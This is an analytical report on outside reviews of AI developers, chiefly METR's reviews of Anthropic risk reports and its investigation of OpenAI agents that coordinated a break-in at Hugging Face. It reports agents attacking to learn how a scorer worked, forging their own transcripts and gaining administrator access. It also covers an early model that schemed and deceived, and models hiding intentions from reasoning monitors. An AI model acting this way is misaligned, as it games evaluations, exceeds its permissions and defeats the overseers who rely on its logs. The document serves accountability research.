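*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that Anthropic's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by a misaligned model that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The report examined nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors.

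They also made three general claims about Claude Opus 4, the main model under review: it was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes of autonomous work, it could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, samples of data from earlier alignment tests, and the internal evidence that Opus 4 had not passed a danger threshold for autonomy. METR also had its own earlier measurements of the length of tasks the models could complete.

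For much of the rest, METR relied on Anthropic's answers. It sent the company a checklist of ten assumptions it expected its assessment to depend on, and asked Anthropic to confirm or explain each. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability. Another was that the company knew of no reason for the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, to look more innocent than it was. The completed checklist was in effect a set of written representations, and METR could not publish the answers.

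METR tried to test the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack, and METR could also approach other staff privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak check. If a fifth of the relevant staff knew an answer was wrong, interviewing one staff member at random would have a 20 per cent chance of revealing it, compared with 89 per cent for ten interviews.

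Follow-up questions revealed more than the interview did. Anthropic first said that training put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing down a bad intention may keep the intention and stop writing it down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The company seems to have given its first answer in good faith, but the answer was unreliable on an important point.

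METR did not verify some of Anthropic's other answers. One was an estimate of how much more "effective compute" Anthropic had used for Opus 4 than for earlier models. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. METR could not directly verify the estimate, which supported the argument that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessors. A developer that set out to deceive METR could probably have passed this review.

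METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. Its main disagreement was about hidden motives. It thought Opus 4 might have learned to conceal bad intentions, or to recognise tests, without reasoning about either in writing, in which case monitors that read its reasoning would find nothing. METR considered this unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because of Opus 4's limitations.

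The absence of a catastrophe since then is weak confirmation, because an uneventful year would still have been the most likely outcome if the yearly risk were one in 1,000 instead of one in 100,000. The correction about training pressure is better evidence of how well the review worked, since it changed a specific statement. Anthropic later also publicly described such pressures in the technical report on its Haiku 4.5 model.

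### Two reviews of the same report in 2026

METR later reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, sometimes while the company was still revising them. It wrote two versions of its review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one for the text of 11 February and one for a revised text it received on 3 March (METR, 2026). Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for that review and shared five passages that it had redacted from the public version of the report, according to METR (2026).

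METR also reviewed the section on automated research and development (R&D) in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew partly on evidence from the Opus 4.6 review and covered changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report (METR, 2026).

Anthropic published its next risk report in August. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also revised its view of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, and disclosed that it had failed to notice a gap in its classifiers for eleven months. During that time, anyone defending a claim like the example about biological weapons would have relied on a safeguard that was not fully working, and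 a sincere written representation would have omitted the gap.

METR reviewed two sections of the August report within about two weeks of each other, on very different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes called their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) "relatively lightweight", and had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced broader access for independent evaluators. METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was much deeper. It came out on 5 November with a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

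| | 2025 sabotage report | August 2026 report: misalignment | August 2026 report: automated R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review published | 28 October 2025 | 20 October 2026 | 5 November 2026 |
| Material | Unredacted report, samples of test data, answers to a checklist | The internal report alone | Private version of the report and extensive internal data |
| Contact with staff | Calls, and one interview to test the answers | None as evidence | Interviews with researchers |
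| Anthropic's control over the text | Checked it before publication and changed nothing | Could veto or redact it and did neither | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR worked with the internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. The data included benchmark scores for models Anthropic had not released. With records like these, METR could form its own view of how fast the company's research was moving, rather than only checking whether Anthropic's argument was coherent.

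Greater access made METR less comfortable with Anthropic's position than it had been in 2025. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about how to combine it.

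This drop in comfort probably has more to do with the models than with reviewers' access. In 2025, much of the case for Opus 4's safety was that it couldn't do long tasks reliably. By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated R&D had saturated, meaning models scored too high for the tests to distinguish a capable model from a more capable one. A reviewer can't solve that problem by reading more of the test results.

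The public also gained less than METR did. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR about what it could not discuss, much as METR had to trust Anthropic in 2025. This is an improvement because METR has less at stake in the answer, but it does not fully solve the problem.

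The redactions make METR's main public figure hard to check. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. One published reason is that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025. That comparison alone supports a rate twice the average of those two years, which may be less than twice the rate in the second year. If progress had been 4 units in the first year, 6 in the second and 10 in the third, the third year's progress would be twice the average of the first two but only about 1.7 times the second year's. METR may have had better evidence for its estimate, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

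In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement is difficult to weigh as evidence because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and news of faster research could attract investors as well as worry regulators. Anthropic has promised its own analysis of the speed-up, which would let readers compare the two accounts.

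### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Because the reviewers were examining a past event rather than a risk report's predictions, they could ask what the agents did and why.

The reviewers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was working as a contractor for METR. This review was separate from the two groups' review of OpenAI's monitoring that summer. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August. They agreed with the company on seven questions about events up to 13 July. The review did not cover OpenAI's safeguards,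 its own investigation or its planned repairs.

#### Finding out what was missing

The team mainly used a copy of the message board, containing more than 70,000 messages and files, and a collection of transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its unedited written reasoning. The team also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. It could not search the company's systems directly or query the main model involved, which OpenAI had encrypted and withdrawn.

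At first, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To test whether these were complete, the team picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the team could trace only three of those. OpenAI searched in more detail and found six. It then repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

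OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The team drew another 100 messages and traced 99 to an agent in this larger collection. With one miss in 100, the share of messages from missing agents is probably below about 5 per cent. This is one of the best completeness checks in any published review of an AI developer, and it needed no special technology. It worked because the team had two overlapping sets of records and could use one to look for gaps in the other.

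With the extra records, the team discovered only on its third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts by making a command appear to return something other than its real result. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contained such falsifications. All those the team found were small and obvious experiments. An earlier search for deception in the smaller collection had missed them.

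In this case, the system under investigation had altered the logs, whereas auditors usually worry that the company will do so. A hash calculated afterwards would not have revealed the false entries.

#### Estimating motives

METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI's scoring program worked, and less to steal answers. To reach that estimate, METR had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. The reviewing agents labelled every motive they found in the written reasoning, then chose a primary one for each transcript.

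Getting information about the scorer, or access to it, appeared as a motive in 97 of the 100 transcripts, and finding solutions or other agents' records appeared in 89. Understanding or reaching the scorer was the primary motive in about 60 per cent of cases, and finding solutions or records was the primary motive in about 30 per cent.

The order of those two motives is uncertain because METR thought they were often hard to tell apart and had no time to check the labels carefully. If the AI agents that did the labelling got 15 of the 60 cases wrong, the two motives would be equally common. The 100 agents studied also came from a single hour, and those that started the attack may have had other motives. The broader finding that nearly all of the 100 were interested in the scorer would hold even if many of the labels were wrong.

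The AI agents that read transcripts for the team ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5 per cent of the attacking agents. It once left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another time it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR noticed no deliberate lies but could not rule them out. Under Ghanem and Al-Bander's lowest-grade rule, the overlap in models and hosting would limit the whole investigation to a grade of 1, despite its unusually good records.

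#### What stayed open

The team couldn't say whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, because these questions were out of scope. It found very little reasoning about hiding from humans, but its searches may have missed clearer cases. It also couldn't rule out that agents had deleted messages, because OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it.

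OpenAI has since reported that agents compromised more of its infrastructure after 13 July. METR's answers about the agreed period can therefore be correct and still omit serious events, so the choice of dates matters as much as the choice of transcripts. OpenAI published its own account on the same day as METR, which had not seen that account beforehand and did not check its claims.

METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, which it needed for the analysis. METR also faced a subtler pressure because it wanted companies to keep inviting investigators in. It disclosed that this affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. Waiving fees or setting up a central fund would not remove this pressure, which accident investigators with a legal right of entry don't face.

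### How often do companies act on findings?

These reviews provide little evidence about how outside scrutiny works in general. In their January 2026 survey of the field, Brundage and colleagues concluded that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. They also found that AI faces less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supplies.

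METR's 2025 review looks closest to assurance level AAL-1, because so much of it rested on Anthropic's statements. The November 2026 assessment had some features of AAL-2, including internal data and interviews, but only on one subject. METR also ran a pilot with four developers, none of which had the right to approve the overall report. However, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* cautions that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

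A good review makes a system safer only if someone acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Harvard study from November 2026, looked for evidence that companies do. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. From these they extracted 1,120 findings and narrowed them down:

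| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| All findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Those that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings with a specific, proportionate and public company response | 25 |
| Significant findings without one | 154 |

The last row accounts for 86 per cent of the significant findings. A company counted as having responded only if it publicly documented a particular measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. This standard is demanding, because a developer that fixed a weakness quietly, or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded.

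The 86 per cent therefore reflects only the repairs outsiders can see, and the share of dangers left unrepaired is probably lower. But the result would be reassuring only if quiet repairs were very common. If companies had silently dealt with half of the 154 findings, 77 would remain, or 43 per cent of all the significant ones. Governments did little to make up for the companies' inaction. The Belfer Center found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings and had taken binding action on only one.

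The study also points out that most reviews lack a second visit. Financial auditors return every year and can see whether last year's weakness is still there, whereas an AI evaluator often tests one model before release and may have no right to test the fix. Casper and his co-authors recommend formal procedures for response, verification and follow-up, modelled on those used in sectors such as food, medicines and transport.

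### What a score for a safety framework measures

Another way to compare companies is to score their published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from December 2025, scored those of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Each mark was a judgement of how far the framework's text met a criterion, and the companies' overall scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent.

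Scoring a document numerically makes omissions easy to see. For example, hardly any company gave a figure for how much risk it would tolerate. The researchers also calculated that a company could reach 52 per cent just by adopting the best practices already in companies' frameworks, so the low scores are not due only to impossible demands.

However, the totals depend on how the headings are weighted. Suppose a framework scores 80 per cent under two headings and 10 per cent under the other two. With equal weights, its total is 45 per cent. If the two weak headings count for 35 per cent each and the two strong ones for 15 per cent each, the same framework scores 31 per cent. Small differences in rank between companies therefore mean very little.

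A more basic limit is that the researchers scored only what companies had promised in writing. A developer could score badly despite careful testing if its published framework was thin, or score well with an excellent framework that it ignored. In Anthropic's case in 2026, a reader of its policy could credit it for having an early warning threshold, but only a reviewer with internal data could argue that its models had plausibly crossed that threshold. No one could have found the eleven-month classifier gap by reading a framework either, since the company itself had missed it.

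Scores of this kind are still useful for the narrower purpose of judging whether a framework can be audited, because one that scores badly for vagueness will give an auditor few criteria to check.

### The developers' side

Developers have reasonable objections to some of these criticisms, most obviously that reviews take time. METR's 2025 review took about ten weeks from the first draft it received to publication. If a developer releases a major model every 110 days or so, a review of that length before each release would take up more than 60 per cent of the interval. Late verdicts are as much of a problem. METR published its verdict on Anthropic's 15 July models 113 days later, by which time a newer model was likely. SecureBio's four business days with OpenAI's Astra model were far too few, but no schedule would satisfy both the evaluator and the release team.

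Reviewers can ease this by working continuously. If they already know the company's tests, staff and records, they only need to examine what is new about each model. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes how developers' internal teams assess a model's capabilities first and then its safeguards, and says that outsiders can support both stages. An outsider who joined at the first stage would have findings ready sooner than one who started after the system was finished.

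Security limits are also partly justified. OpenAI withdrew the main model in the Hugging Face incident because it was dangerous, and giving investigators access would have meant running it again. Anthropic argues, plausibly, that publishing the causes of faster research would help rivals speed up. That is a reason to withhold the details from the public, but not from a second reviewer under the same confidentiality terms, who could check whether METR had read the evidence correctly.

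Developers have sometimes changed a model before release after an outside warning. In its May 2025 technical report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic disclosed that Apollo Research had advised against releasing an early version because it schemed and deceived too readily. Anthropic released a later version after further training, though it had seen related problems in its own tests and might have made the changes without Apollo's warning. When METR reviewed the released model, it could discuss the early version with Apollo, and Anthropic gave METR evidence about how it had dealt with a "deceptive AI" persona in early versions.

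More often, the visible result of a review has been a better document. Between drafts of METR's 2025 review, the number of significant issues fell from six to three and minor ones from 17 to nine, largely because Anthropic revised its report. METR's questions also prompted the correction about training pressure, and Anthropic proposed steps to reduce such pressure in future models. Opus 4 was already in use by then, so any benefit from those steps would be limited to its successors.
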